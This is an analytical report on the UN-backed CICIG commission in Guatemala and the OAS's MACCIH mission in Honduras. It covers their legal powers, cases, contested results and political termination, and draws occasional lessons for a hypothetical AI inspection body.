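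Article 3 also obliged state officials to hand over documents, make statements and cooperate "without delay" when CICIG asked. CICIG could report officials for disciplinary proceedings if they obstructed it. Private people and companies had no such duty. CICIG could interview them under Article 6 and collect whatever they chose to provide, but it needed a Guatemalan prosecutor to compel them and, for a search or a wiretap, a judge as well.

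Article 6 gave CICIG's staff freedom of movement and access without notice to all state premises, including military bases and prisons, within the limits of the constitution. It also gave them free access to documents. In English this right covers records held by "the relevant persons or entities", which could include a company. In the Spanish version of the United Nations agreement, the entities are *estatales* (belonging to the state). The two texts have equal authority, so a company could have relied on the Spanish to keep its files closed.

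The agreement's biggest gap for AI inspection is access to private records. If an AI inspectorate copied Articles 3 and 6, its inspectors could question any official who deals with AI and enter any government computing centre, but they would have no clear right to a private developer's training records. CICIG could work despite this gap because its main targets worked for the state or needed accomplices there.

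In the rest of Article 6, Guatemala promised that the attorney general, who heads the public prosecutor's office, would appoint special prosecutors to work with CICIG, and that the police would help create units to support them. The executive would also send Congress the legal reforms they needed, which Congress had no obligation to pass.

Under Article 7, CICIG was funded by voluntary contributions, which the UN Development Programme managed in a trust fund. The budget reached about $20 million in 2009, then fell to between $11 million and $15 million a year from 2012 to 2015. By 2018 donors had given $167 million, according to International Crisis Group, with the United States, Sweden and the European Commission giving the most. Because the money came from donors, a large donor could weaken CICIG by cutting its funding, but the Guatemalan government could not.

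The agreement protects CICIG's staff, premises and papers, and Article 8 commits the government to protecting witnesses after CICIG has left, but it provides no means of enforcing that commitment after the departure. The Spanish version of Article 10 also contains an error. The English list of the commissioner's protections begins with immunity from arrest, while the Spanish list begins with an exemption from immigration rules, which it repeats three lines later. The commissioner was probably still protected from arrest, since both versions grant the status of a diplomat under the Vienna Convention, but a hostile prosecutor could have tried to exploit the discrepancy.

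Under the agreement, only the UN could end its cooperation early. Article 11 let it withdraw if Guatemala's failure to cooperate interfered with CICIG's work, if the state passed no laws to disband the clandestine groups, or if donors gave too little money. Guatemala had to wait for the two-year term in Article 14 to run out. The right to withdraw was weak protection against a hostile government, because the UN's penalty for obstruction was to leave, which is what an obstructive government would want. Article 12 left disputes to negotiation, so no outside judge could rule that Guatemala had broken its promises.

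### Working through Guatemalan prosecutors

CICIG needed a cooperative attorney general from the start. In January 2008 its first commissioner, the Spanish prosecutor Carlos Castresana, signed a cooperation agreement with the attorney general, Juan Luis Florido, that provided for a unit of vetted Guatemalan prosecutors to handle CICIG's cases. Within months Castresana was asking the new president, Álvaro Colom, to dismiss Florido, who resigned in July. The unit, later known as FECI, began work under Florido's successor.

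CICIG faced a harder fight in 2010, when Colom appointed Conrado Reyes as attorney general. It presented evidence that Reyes had criminal connections, which he denied, and the Constitutional Court annulled the appointment within days. The agreement gave CICIG no say in choosing an attorney general, so it relied on presenting evidence publicly, at a time when its reputation was high. CICIG had recently solved the murder of a lawyer named Rosenberg, clearing Colom of an accusation that might have brought down the government. Castresana resigned that summer, frustrated by the government's lack of cooperation. At the end of the year Claudia Paz y Paz, a human rights lawyer and former judge, became attorney general with CICIG's support.

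During these years CICIG also worked on the tools its cases would need. Congress passed laws on witness protection and plea bargains and, with CICIG's technical help, a law against organised crime that allowed wiretaps. The government set up special courts for high-risk cases, with vetted judges whom powerful defendants would find harder to bribe or frighten.

The second commissioner, Francisco Dall'Anese, kept a lower profile and left the lead to Paz y Paz. Gavigan thinks this wasted a good opportunity, since by then CICIG had both experienced investigators and an ideal partner. In 2013 Dall'Anese published a letter defending the integrity of the genocide trial of the former dictator Efraín Ríos Montt, and the government used it as a reason to ask for his removal.

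When his successor, the Colombian jurist Iván Velásquez, took over, President Otto Pérez Molina was insisting that CICIG train institutions, start no new investigations and prepare to close. Velásquez instead made political corruption the priority, arguing that criminal networks obtained their impunity through corruption. Critics thought this stretched the mandate. Both sides could cite the loose wording of Article 1, and because no court was responsible for interpreting the agreement, the commissioner's reading prevailed in practice.

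### La Línea: from a wiretap to a resignation

The customs fraud known as La Línea ("the line") shows how the work was divided. Importers arranged by telephone to bribe a network of officials and middlemen in return for lower duties.

CICIG helped the prosecutor's office set up the wiretaps, according to Open Society Foundations' *Talking Justice*. CICIG could not tap phones on its own authority. The taps relied on the organised crime law it had helped draft and on authorisation from a Guatemalan court. CICIG and the prosecutors then collected and analysed the evidence together.

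CICIG's term was due to end in September 2015, and Pérez Molina would decide whether to ask for another, as Open Society Justice Initiative's *Unfinished Business* (2015) pointed out that March. The government had set up a board to evaluate the commission. An official who assisted the board told International Crisis Group that the board's staff had orders to make CICIG look ineffective so that the government could justify ending it.

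With CICIG facing closure, Velásquez decided to go public. On 16 April he and the attorney general, Thelma Aldana, whom President Pérez Molina had appointed, announced the case, and the police arrested about twenty people, including the head of the tax authority. Refusing to extend CICIG would now have looked like a cover-up. According to Truthout's *Corruption, Impunity and the International Commission Against Impunity in Guatemala*, the president said at a press conference a week later that he had asked the UN to extend it for two years.

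Large street protests followed. Vice President Roxana Baldetti resigned in May, and the police arrested her in August, when investigators had evidence that she and the president had led the network. As a sitting president, Pérez Molina had immunity, so CICIG and the attorney general had to ask for its removal before he could be charged. The Supreme Court forwarded their request, and Congress approved it on 1 September. He resigned the next day, and a judge soon sent him to jail to await trial. He denied any crime, according to International Crisis Group's *Crutch to Catalyst?* (2016). Three years later he was still in prison and on trial, and he said the case was political.

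CICIG supplied technical skill, persistence and a commissioner whom the president could not dismiss. Guatemalan officials took every step that required legal authority. Had Aldana refused to cooperate, CICIG could have done little as a complementary prosecutor. Velásquez also needed luck. Gavigan attributes the upheaval to an unplanned convergence of striking cases, firm American support and a public sick of corruption. For seven years before that, CICIG had exposed corrupt officials without changing much about how Guatemala worked.

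Critics can still fairly question the timing of the announcement. An investigator whose own survival is at stake has an interest in publicizing a case, even if the case is sound. An AI inspectorate with a short renewable term could easily face the same conflict of interest, and a developer under investigation would quickly point it out.

### What CICIG achieved, and how anyone knows

Reinold (2023), in *How to 'make law count'*, credits CICIG with more than 200 investigations, charges against more than 160 high-level officials and an 85% success rate in resolving cases. The figures come from Transparency International and WOLA, both campaigning organisations, and WOLA had lobbied for the commission from the beginning. The success rate means little without a definition of a resolved case. Reinold, who interviewed more than thirty people for the study, suggests also considering who faces prosecution.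 CICIG did well by that test, since it reached a president and a vice president whom most Guatemalans had assumed to be untouchable.

IBI Consultants found only fragmentary evidence that the police and prosecutors had improved. The best evidence of improvement is the share of killings that the authorities solved, which rose from 7% in 2006 to 28% in 2013, according to International Crisis Group. Taylor, in *Lessons From Guatemala's Commission Against Impunity*, reports a similar fall in impunity, from 95% to 72% between 2006 and 2012.

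Here, a case counts as solved if the state filed charges, whether or not it won a conviction. Crisis Group took its 2006 figure from a UN expert on unlawful killings and its 2013 figure from CICIG's own annual report, so some of the rise may come from a change in how cases were counted. That probably does not explain all of a fourfold increase. Even after the increase, more than seven in ten killings led to no charges.

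The boldest claim about CICIG is that it saved lives. Guatemala's murder rate fell by an average of 5% a year after 2007, while the rate in a comparison group of nine countries in the region rose by 1% a year. International Crisis Group built this group as a "synthetic control" to estimate what would have happened in Guatemala without CICIG. It weighted the countries so that their average matched Guatemala's trends from 2000 to 2006 in murders, income per head, household consumption and infant mortality. El Salvador has 38% of the weight, the Dominican Republic 18%, Nicaragua 13% and the other six countries the rest.

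Its analysts then compared how much the murder rates in Guatemala and the mixture had changed after 2007. They found 2.77 fewer murders per 100,000 people per year in Guatemala than they would have expected without CICIG. Multiplied by each year's population, that is about 3,279 fewer killings from 2007 to 2014. The better-known figure of more than 4,500 is based on the assumption that the same average effect continued until 2017, but the analysis did not measure the years after 2014.

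Crisis Group's analysis is better than comparing Guatemala with its own past, but its causal claim is still shaky. Crisis Group argues that any rival explanation would have to start exactly in 2007, when CICIG was founded. Yet Guatemala's murder rate kept rising until 2009. A delayed effect is plausible, since new laws and new units take time to work, but other changes around 2009 could also explain the fall.

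Murder rates also fell in countries without a commission. Colombia's had been falling since 2002, and Honduras's fell sharply after 2011, five years before it had a commission. The method also depends on the assumption that it was "largely chance" that Guatemala got a CICIG and its neighbours did not. This is hard to reconcile with the years of lobbying for one by Guatemalan organisations, which might have pushed for better policing in any case. Crisis Group also mentions local causes, such as better street lighting, safer buses and improved emergency care, but considers that these changed little around 2007. It published no margin of error with the estimate.

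Crisis Group writes in its executive summary that CICIG "contributed" to the reduction in homicides, but its main analysis uses the more careful "associated with", as does The Monkey Cage's *Central Americans are fleeing violence. Guatemala's judicial reform model could help* (2018). Sutton (2016), in *Building Accountability from the Inside Out*, put the fall since the 2009 peak at about a third and thought CICIG could not claim sole credit. The more careful wording is right. CICIG very likely helped prosecutors solve more murders, and catching more killers may well have deterred others, but nobody can say with confidence how many lives that saved.

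Surveys cited by International Crisis Group found that in 2017 about 70% of Guatemalans trusted CICIG and 18% did not, and that more than 80% said they would protest in support of it and the attorney general's office. 33% had confidence in the government of Jimmy Morales, which ended CICIG two years later.

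## Guatemala, 2016 to 2026: how the government ended CICIG and what followed

Jimmy Morales, a television comedian and political newcomer, won Guatemala's presidency in 2015 after CICIG's cases had forced out his predecessor and discredited many of his rivals. He promised to work closely with the commission. In April 2016 he asked for an extension that would keep it in the country until 3 September 2019, according to JURIST's *Guatemala top court blocks UN team's removal* (2019). In August 2017 he tried to expel the commission's head.

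In between, CICIG and the attorney general's office had accused Morales's brother and son of fraud, then investigated illegal campaign money in his party, FCN-Nación, and accused Morales himself. International Crisis Group's *Curtain Falls on Guatemala's International Commission against Impunity* (2019), published the day CICIG closed, notes that the brother and son had recently been acquitted.

### The expulsion order of August 2017

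On 27 August 2017 Morales declared Iván Velásquez, CICIG's Colombian commissioner, *persona non grata* and ordered him to leave. Governments normally use this declaration against foreign diplomats, and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not require them to give reasons. Morales justified his declaration by claiming that Velásquez had put pressure on the legislative process and publicly accused Guatemalans without respect for due process, according to JURIST's *Guatemala court blocks president's expulsion of UN anti-corruption official* (2017). He also cited the constitution and the Vienna Convention, US Expat Costa Rica reported.

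The agreement had given the commissioner diplomatic status, which protected him from arrest. But a host state can expel a diplomat, so the same status gave Morales an argument for expelling him. The UN holds that states cannot declare UN officials *persona non grata*, because those officials do not represent a foreign government. CICIG was not a UN body, so it could not simply rely on that position.

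Morales's order to remove Velásquez failed within a day. The foreign minister did not carry it out, and Morales dismissed him. Hours later the Constitutional Court issued what An-Najah National University (2017) described as a temporary injunction, and Velásquez stayed. In September Congress refused to lift Morales's immunity, which protected him from prosecution.

Guatemalans began to call the president's supporters the "pact of the corrupt". *Guatemala* (2019), by FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, lists among them the mayor of the capital, the national association of municipalities, army officers implicated in wartime atrocities, and business and religious leaders linked to corruption cases. FIDH firmly supported CICIG, and the label is hostile, but the list helps explain why the conflict continued after the court blocked the order. Ten years of prosecutions had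 given many powerful people, including some members of Congress, a reason to want the commission gone.

### Visas, police and a television address

During 2018 the government and its allies used measures that were harder for a court to stop. Congress changed the definition of illegal campaign financing, the offence at the centre of the case against the president's party. In March and July the national police withdrew officers who had helped with CICIG's investigations and guarded its staff. FIDH treats both as part of one campaign, though it is harder to establish why each deputy voted for the change.

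In August Morales announced that Guatemala would not renew the agreement when it expired a year later. Soldiers appeared in the television broadcast and near the commission's offices. The decision not to renew was the only step that was clearly lawful, because the renewal clause did not oblige Guatemala to agree to another term.

In September, with a year of the term left, the foreign ministry refused to let Velásquez back into the country. It also denied courtesy visas to eleven CICIG staff members, whom the government expelled on 18 December. The Constitutional Court ordered the government to admit Velásquez and the eleven staff members and not to restrict the movement of CICIG's officials. Ministers said they would not comply, and Velásquez ran the commission from abroad.

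The court had kept Velásquez in Guatemala in 2017 but could not bring him back in 2018, largely because he was already in the country the first time and abroad the second. In 2017 the government had to act to remove him, and once the court suspended the removal order, officials could comply by leaving him alone. In 2018 the government could keep him out by doing nothing. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem if its staff rotated in and out of the country or worked through accounts that someone else could leave switched off.

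Officials defied the court most openly in early January 2019, when they detained Yilen Osorio, a CICIG investigator, at Guatemala City's airport for almost 24 hours. Attorney General Consuelo Porras, whom Morales had appointed the previous May, ordered the arrest of the officials responsible. The police helped to arrest two junior immigration officers but refused to take them to the courthouse, according to NISGUA, an American solidarity group. Osorio eventually entered the country. FIDH notes that Guatemala's criminal code sets a prison term of one to three years for officials who disobey a court. Porras never used that provision against the president, the interior minister or the foreign minister.

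### The termination notice of January 2019

On 7 January 2019 Foreign Minister Sandra Jovel handed the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, a letter in New York ending the agreement within 24 hours. Domestically, the government acted through a decree, Acuerdo Gubernativo 2-2019 (Icefi, 2019). Morales defended the decision at a press conference in Guatemala City, where he stood with cabinet members and several people whom CICIG had accused, or their relatives (Elisabeth Malkin, *Guatemala Expels U.N.-Backed Anti-Corruption Panel, Claiming Overreach*, 2019, republished by the office of US Representative Norma Torres).

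Guterres "strongly rejected" the letter and said he expected Guatemala to fulfil its obligations under the agreement, according to UN News' *Guatemala* (2019). He had the better legal case, since only the UN had a right to withdraw early. Morales replied, in effect, that CICIG had broken the agreement first. PBI USA's *Constitutional crisis escalates in Guatemala* (2019) reports his claim that it had violated domestic laws and international agreements, above all under Velásquez. There was no outside tribunal to hear that claim, so the dispute went to Guatemala's own judges.

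On 9 January the Constitutional Court suspended the termination by four votes to one, according to LatinAmerican Post's *CICIG provokes a power struggle in Guatemala*. It also told the authorities to instruct civil servants to cooperate with the commission, Rappler reported. The ruling was provisional, but it kept the agreement in force for its remaining eight months. The commission still could not work normally, because much of its staff left the country for a time and the police had withdrawn every officer assigned to it by the end of January.

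In December the solicitor general had asked for the removal of Constitutional Court judges' immunity so that prosecutors could charge them over their rulings. On 9 January, the day of the CICIG decision, the Supreme Court sent the request against three of them to Congress. Two weeks later the Constitutional Court unanimously suspended it (Corte de Constitucionalidad, *CC otorga amparo provisional a PDH y suspende diligencias de antejuicio*, 2019). The court had little choice if it wanted to keep working, but suspending proceedings against its own members made it easy for its opponents to accuse it of protecting itself.

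Opponents hung banners showing the judges' faces and the words "traitors to the homeland", and somebody circulated their telephone numbers online. Demonstrators once padlocked the court's doors. In October 2019, seven weeks after CICIG closed, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights asked Guatemala to protect four of the judges (*Resolución 56/2019*, 2019). The government had told the Inter-American Commission that citizens were using their right to free expression and that the police knew of no direct threats.

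The commission's mandate ended on 3 September 2019, the date Morales had requested. The court had stopped him from ending the agreement early, but it could not stop him from letting it lapse, because Guatemala had committed to it only until that date.

His successor, Alejandro Giammattei, said as president-elect that he would not reverse the decision. CICIG had helped to imprison Giammattei in 2010 over the killing of seven prisoners, and the courts later exonerated him. He promised a state-funded replacement under three Guatemalan commissioners. International Crisis Group doubted that commissioners chosen by the new government would be independent.

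### How CICIG lost Washington

In 2015, scandal and American pressure had led Otto Pérez Molina to ask for an extension of CICIG's mandate, though he wanted to close the commission. Morales faced protests, and most Guatemalans still trusted CICIG, but the American pressure had mostly ended.

The United States was CICIG's main donor, contributing almost $45 million. Guatemalan politicians and business figures, many of them worried about the investigations, lobbied hard in Washington to end that support. They had their first clear success in May 2018, when a hold in Congress froze $5 million, a large sum for a commission of CICIG's size. The American embassy confirmed the release of the funds in September, according to a press report that FIDH cites, but by then Morales had announced that he would not renew the commission's agreement.

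The lobbyists' most effective story was about the Bitkovs, a Russian family who had come to Guatemala to escape persecution at home. Guatemalan prosecutors, with CICIG's help, accused them of obtaining identity documents through corruption, and courts convicted them in two trials. The family said that CICIG was working with the Russian government. That allegation appealed to American politicians who cared much more about Russia than about customs fraud in Guatemala.

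*Democracy in Peril*, a 2019 CSIS commentary by Mark Schneider, a former senior adviser at the Washington think tank, answers the allegation. The foreign affairs committees of the US Congress found no evidence of an alliance with Russia, and the initial concern about false passports had come from American sources. On the day the Bitkovs were convicted, the court also held 39 others responsible for passport fraud, including migration officers. This evidence makes a Russian plot very unlikely. It does not settle whether people who were fleeing persecution deserved prison over their papers, a question that gave the campaign much of its emotional force.

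Morales meanwhile helped the Trump administration. He moved Guatemala's embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, backed American efforts to remove Venezuela's president, and in July 2019 signed an agreement that would make many asylum seekers apply in Guatemala instead of the United States. The United States did not sign the September 2018 statement by CICIG's donors regretting the decision not to renew the commission's mandate.

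Schneider reports that Morales's 24-hour ultimatum "crossed the line" and that American officials questioned it sharply in private. They objected to how he was ending the commission, but their complaints did not amount to an effort to save it.

International Crisis Group concludes that CICIG had a worthy mandate and public support but lacked sufficient American support in its last years. That is plausible, though it may give Washington too much weight. Morales was himself under investigation, whereas Pérez Molina was not yet publicly under investigation when he agreed to extend the commission in 2015. Morales also could not run for re-election, so the commission's popularity threatened him less. Strong American pressure might have changed his mind, but it would have had to outweigh his fear of prosecution.

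An AI inspectorate in the United States would be in a weaker political position than CICIG ever was. CICIG could at least hope that a more powerful government would pressure Guatemala, but no government could pressure Washington in the same way. American companies also have far better access to Congress than a group of Guatemalan businessmen does.

### The case against CICIG

Morales's motives were obvious, but some of his complaints predated his quarrel with CICIG and came from people with less to hide. The main charge was overreach. Jovel accused CICIG of interfering in Guatemala's internal affairs, and Morales told reporters that it had endangered "public security and governability".

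Schneider replies that CICIG could investigate but never made an arrest, searched a building or prosecuted a case on its own, and that it always needed the attorney general's office and court orders. He is right about arrests and searches, but he goes too far in calling the commission only "an adviser and investigating partner". As a complementary prosecutor, CICIG could take its evidence to a judge over the public prosecutor's objection. It also strongly influenced the choice of attorney general, as its 2010 campaign against Conrado Reyes had shown. The critics were mostly complaining about CICIG's political power, which was considerable at its height even though its legal powers were modest.

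Critics also complained that CICIG interfered in legislation. In 2016 and 2017 Velásquez campaigned for constitutional amendments on the justice system, which stalled in Congress, and Morales's accusation of pressure on the legislative process came soon afterwards. CICIG's defenders reply that the agreement told it to recommend reforms, and Schneider adds that all three branches of government had asked it for proposals. FIDH counts 34 proposed legal reforms, of which Congress passed a minority, so deputies evidently felt able to refuse. But the critics had a point, because CICIG was investigating several of the deputies who voted on its proposals, which gave it leverage over Congress that an ordinary adviser does not have.

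CICIG pursued politicians on both the right and the left, although Morales also accused it of "selective and partial justice" and others said that it favoured the left. Its targets on the right included Pérez Molina and former president Alfonso Portillo. Those on the left included former president Álvaro Colom, nine members of his cabinet and the presidential candidate Sandra Torres. Both candidates in the 2019 run-off had faced CICIG investigations, and police detained Torres the day before the commission closed. This record makes it hard to call CICIG partisan, though it could still have chosen its cases badly or timed its announcements for effect.

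The complaint about pre-trial detention was more serious. Morales claimed that CICIG used long imprisonment before trial as "a form of psychological torture", and alleged witness tampering and illegal deals with convicted criminals. Schneider answers that no judge had ordered an investigation of any CICIG official for intimidating or bribing witnesses. He adds that Guatemalan judges made every decision to detain, and that CICIG had pressed for changes to the detention laws. He also says that fewer than 40% of the people CICIG investigated were in pre-trial detention, and that those detainees made up 1.1% of the country's prisoners.

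Those figures are a weak defense of CICIG. Its share of all prisoners is irrelevant, and just under 40% is high for people whom no court has convicted. Pérez Molina had been in custody for four years when the commission left, and the customs case against him still had no verdict. Guatemala's slow courts were largely to blame, and defendants cause delays too. But a prosecutor who offers a plea bargain to someone facing years in jail before trial has a great deal of leverage, no matter who ordered the detention.

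The complaint that bears most directly on an AI inspectorate was that nobody could hold CICIG's staff to account. The commission announced many of its cases at press conferences, and its international staff had immunity. Morales's brother and son successfully defended themselves in court against the charges, but they could not sue the commission over its accusations. Defenders could reply that judges checked every arrest and search and that the Secretary-General could lift the commissioner's immunity, but neither safeguard gives a remedy to a person whom the commission has wrongly accused in public. A developer whose share price fell after an inspector's mistaken statement would raise the same objection.

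Guatemala and the UN could have addressed all of these complaints without closing CICIG, by agreeing at renewal on an outside reviewer, a complaints procedure or rules about public statements. Morales instead asked to end the commission, which suggests that its faults were not his main concern.

### Reprisals against those who stayed

The commission left much work unfinished. According to FIDH, CICIG and the public prosecutor had brought 660 people to court and won more than 400 convictions. Schneider gives 680 and 310. By either count, a few hundred defendants had been acquitted or were still awaiting a verdict when CICIG closed.

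Some of CICIG's gains disappeared before it left the country. According to International Crisis Group, 94.2% of homicides went unpunished in 2018, up from 72% in 2012. If the counts are comparable, impunity had returned almost to its old level. Crisis Group attributes the rise to criminal networks that had learned to obstruct investigations again as political support for CICIG faded.

Porras had said she would strengthen FECI, the unit of Guatemalan prosecutors that had worked with CICIG. She did not say whether her office would hire the dozens of Guatemalan professionals who had worked for CICIG itself. In 2021 she dismissed FECI's head, Juan Francisco Sandoval, who went into exile. Virginia Laparra, who had led the unit's office in Quetzaltenango, went to prison in February 2022 and spent almost two years there. A court convicted her of abuse of authority over complaints she had filed against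 a judge.

Under its new head, Rafael Curruchiche, FECI kept its name and powers but changed its targets. Curruchiche ran the case against Semilla, the party of Bernardo Arévalo, who won the 2023 presidential election. Porras tried to prevent Arévalo's inauguration with allegations of fraud that she never proved, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Guatemala's new attorney general vows to dismantle predecessor's 'repressive' legacy* (2026). The United States and other countries imposed sanctions on her for obstructing anti-corruption work. She has denied the accusations.

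CICIG had spent years training this unit and had counted it as a lasting achievement. After CICIG left, the prosecutors' skills and legal tools remained useful to whoever controlled the attorney general's office. The same could happen to a national office that international inspectors had trained to read an AI developer's internal records.

Prosecutors also pursued CICIG's former staff. In June 2025 they announced arrest orders for Velásquez and the former attorney general, Thelma Aldana. The case, which they named Fraudulent Agreements, grew out of CICIG's investigation of Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction company that had bribed officials across Latin America. Sandoval was among the other targets, according to Prensa Libre's *Sala deja sin efecto órdenes de captura contra Juan Francisco Sandoval* (2026). Interpol refused to circulate the orders abroad because they did not meet its requirements.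 The refusal protected Velásquez and Aldana, who were outside Guatemala, but not the prosecutors who had stayed.

Some of the older cases also failed in court. In 2019 Schneider counted the imprisonment of members of the Lorenzana and Mendoza drug trafficking families among CICIG's successes. Prensa Libre's *Los Lorenzana, Mendoza y Huistas* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the Guatemalan court files on those two families and a third clan contained dismissals and acquittals as well as convictions. But in the customs case, a court convicted Pérez Molina and his vice president, Roxana Baldetti, in December 2022 and sentenced each to 16 years.

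### After the change of attorney general in 2026

Porras's term ended in May 2026, and Gabriel García Luna succeeded her as attorney general. He called her administration "repressive and vengeful" and said she had dismissed between 800 and 1,000 employees in eight years. He set up a commission to review the cases of people whom the office had persecuted, and began to reopen cases in which it had let suspects go. Prensa Libre's *Cambios en el Ministerio Público* (2026) reported that the staff changes had reached FECI by June. The office also dismissed Leonor Morales, a prosecutor who had tried to annul the 2023 election, and six other officials, according to La Nación's *Destituyen a fiscal guatemalteca que intentó anular elecciones de 2023*.

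The courts have moved more slowly. On 6 July an appeals court withdrew the arrest orders against Velásquez, Aldana and 21 others to comply with a Supreme Court ruling from April. Díaz's *Revocan órdenes de captura contra Thelma Aldana e Iván Velásquez* (2026) explains that the appeals court had exceeded its powers by issuing the orders, because only the judge supervising an investigation can order an arrest. Díaz also reports that the files remain open and that FECI can ask the proper judge for new orders, although Prensa Libre's *Sala deja sin efecto órdenes de captura de exfiscales* (2026) described the 23 as free of proceedings.

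The decision therefore did not confirm the immunity that the agreement had given CICIG's staff. Velásquez is safe for now because prosecutors went to the wrong court and FECI has new leadership. A later attorney general could try again.

At the end of July a judge also refused to order the arrest of Curruchiche and another of Porras's former chief prosecutors, according to Prensa Libre's *Jueza rechaza emitir órdenes de captura contra los exjefes fiscales* (2026). The Constitutional Court, which had protected CICIG each time Morales moved against it, has new judges for 2026 to 2031. Impunity Watch's *La Nueva Corte de Constitucionalidad* (2026) found that their selection lacked transparency and put political interests ahead of merit.

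Most of the exiles were still waiting to return in August, when the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights heard their complaints. The public prosecutor's office itself spoke of "co-optation" and "criminalisation" under Porras (España 2026, *MP expone ante CIDH uso indebido de la justicia*). The exiles replied that the prosecutions and arrest orders that drove them out were still in force (España 2026, *Los exiliados guatemaltecos llevan a la CIDH una advertencia*), and they asked for a public policy on safe return. The government proposed a mechanism for their return and said they could come back "eventually" (Jordan 2026, *Para el retorno de los exiliados Gobierno propone mecanismo*), but an analyst warned that the plan could run into legal conflict.

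## Honduras and El Salvador: commissions modelled on CICIG

In 2015, while CICIG's customs case was bringing down Guatemala's president, Hondurans were protesting theft from their social security institute. A criminal network led by the institute's director had embezzled an estimated $300 million, about $90 million of which helped pay for President Juan Orlando Hernández's 2013 campaign, according to WOLA's *A Year of Setbacks to Honduras’ Anti-Corruption Efforts*. Hundreds of thousands of people marched to demand Hernández's resignation and an international commission.

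Hernández stayed in office but gave way on the commission. He invited the UN and the Organization of American States (OAS) to mediate a national dialogue, and in January 2016 he signed an agreement with the OAS for a mission known by its Spanish initials, MACCIH. JURIST's *Honduras joins with international NGO to form anti-corruption group* (2016) put the mission's funding at $32 million.

### MACCIH: supervising other people's prosecutors

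Under Article 3 of the OAS's *Agreement Between the Government of the Republic of Honduras* (2016), MACCIH could select and certify a group of Honduran judges and prosecutors, then advise and supervise them. It could also choose the cases on which it would collaborate. Unlike CICIG, it could not open its own investigations or join a case as complementary prosecutor. The selected prosecutors formed a special unit, UFECIC, inside the Attorney General's office. They acted "by delegation of the Attorney General", so the legal authority to charge anyone stayed with that office.

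Before the signing, a commentary published by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, warned that leaving this unit vaguely defined was "risky and unacceptable". It called for the agreement to let the mission pick the prosecutors and the cases, and the signed version largely does so. But the unit still belonged to the attorney general's office, and MACCIH had no standing in court if that office lost interest.

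Honduras kept more control over MACCIH than Guatemala had over CICIG. The government had to approve the mission's head, whose title was spokesperson. Either side could end the agreement on 60 days' notice, whereas Guatemala had to wait for a term to expire. Under Article 7, if an institution obstructed the mission, the mission had to complain to the responsible official, then to the head of the institution, then to the government's liaison. After that, the mission could only describe the problem in its half-yearly report, which the OAS gave to the government before the public saw it.

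The agreement was better than CICIG's in one respect, because it gave Honduran support staff immunity for their official acts, even after they left the mission. Guatemala had refused this immunity to its own citizens on CICIG's staff.

### How the Honduran Congress fought back

The mission and UFECIC soon began investigating members of Congress. In the case they called Pandora, they traced about $11.7 million meant for farming projects to foundations and NGOs, which had passed some of it to the campaigns of the two traditional parties, including Hernández's campaign.

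Legislators under investigation could rewrite the law that governed the cases, which Guatemala's president could not do alone. Prosecutors accused four members of Congress of altering the national budget to block UFECIC's investigations, in a case known as the "impunity pact". The Pandora case stalled for months because a reform of the state's audit body had weakened the prosecutors' ability to pursue it. In 2019 Congress also adopted a decree on parliamentary immunity. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026), Honduran law still bars sanctions against legislators for what they do in their official capacity.

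None of these changes amended the agreement with the OAS. An AI inspectorate would be vulnerable in the same way. A legislature could leave the host agreement intact but narrow the domestic definition of a frontier model, or require another agency to finish its own review before inspectors saw any records.

Lawyers for the accused legislators also challenged the agreement itself in court, and the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court agreed to hear them, according to American University's *The MACCIH Monitor Issue 4*. The mission survived, but the courts remained a weak point. González, summarising a discussion at the Inter-American Dialogue in Washington, reports that three of the four cases the speakers discussed had gone to the Supreme Court, whose magistrates Congress appoints.

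Some of the mission's problems were internal. Its first spokesperson, Juan Jiménez Mayor, left, and the government did not at first accept the prosecutor the OAS proposed to replace him. Critics accused the OAS secretary general, Luis Almagro, of giving the mission too little support and mismanaging its money.

In December 2019, weeks before the mission's four-year term ended, Congress passed a nonbinding measure against extending it. A poll the month before had found that 75% of Hondurans wanted the mission to stay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corruption in Honduras* (2020). The decision remained with Hernández, but the vote allowed him to present the end of the mission as the wish of elected representatives.

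The talks on renewal broke down because the government insisted that the mission stop working with UFECIC, according to the OAS statement reported in iNFOnews' *Honduras government fails to extend anti-corruption mission*. The OAS refused, and the mandate lapsed on 19 January 2020. The government said it regretted the failure to agree but had taken account of complaints about "excesses" by the mission, Pulse Nigeria reported. That complaint is harder to sustain against the mission than against CICIG, because Honduran prosecutors filed every charge. Still, a defendant might reasonably object that foreigners had helped to choose those prosecutors and their cases.

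American pressure was as half-hearted as it had been in Guatemala. The US Congress had funded MACCIH, and the Trump administration asked Honduras to renew it. But the administration's recent meetings with Honduran officials had been mostly about migration, and the acting homeland security secretary had just praised the country as a "valued and proven partner". The Congressional Research Service also cites analysts who thought Washington's muted response to CICIG's closure had led Hernández to expect few consequences for closing MACCIH.

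### What became of the cases

Counts of MACCIH's cases vary. A summary published by El Pulso (2020) lists 12 cases against 116 people, 74 of them public officials, by May 2019. The Congressional Research Service gives 11 cases and 112 people as of December 2019. In its closing statement, reproduced by Caribbean News Global, the OAS claimed 14 cases and 133 people. The Congressional Research Service's lower figure may cover only cases brought by the joint teams with UFECIC. Any of these totals is respectable for four years' work by a mission that could not prosecute.

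Very little of the mission's work in Honduras lasted. The best-known conviction was of former first lady Rosa Elena Bonilla, whom a court sentenced to 58 years in 2019 for embezzlement and fraud. The Supreme Court ordered a retrial in March 2020, two months after the mission left. In August a court dismissed the charges against 22 people in the Pandora case, including five sitting members of Congress. In November another court acquitted nine of the ten defendants in a case about inflated contracts for a dam. In December the Constitutional Chamber ruled in favour of ten of the sixteen people accused of corruption over the hydroelectric project on Indigenous land that the murdered activist Berta Cáceres had opposed. Only one of the four legislators in the "impunity pact" case was still awaiting trial.

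Congress's most effective measure may have been a new penal code, which took effect in June 2020. It cut sentences for corruption and let people sentenced to less than five years avoid prison if they repaid the money. That December, 14 former officials of the social security institute, including its director, won a partial victory under the new code when they were acquitted of public corruption charges over the theft that had led to the street protests.

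WOLA, which campaigned for such missions, attributes the series of rulings to corrupt influence over judges. The timing supports this explanation but does not prove it for every case. The court in the dam case cited insufficient evidence, and some of the prosecutions may have been weak.

UFECIC ended when the mission did. Its successor, UFERCO, inherited 26 pending cases and 116 lines of investigation with half the staff. At the end of 2020 it had eight prosecutors, two of whom were off work for health reasons.

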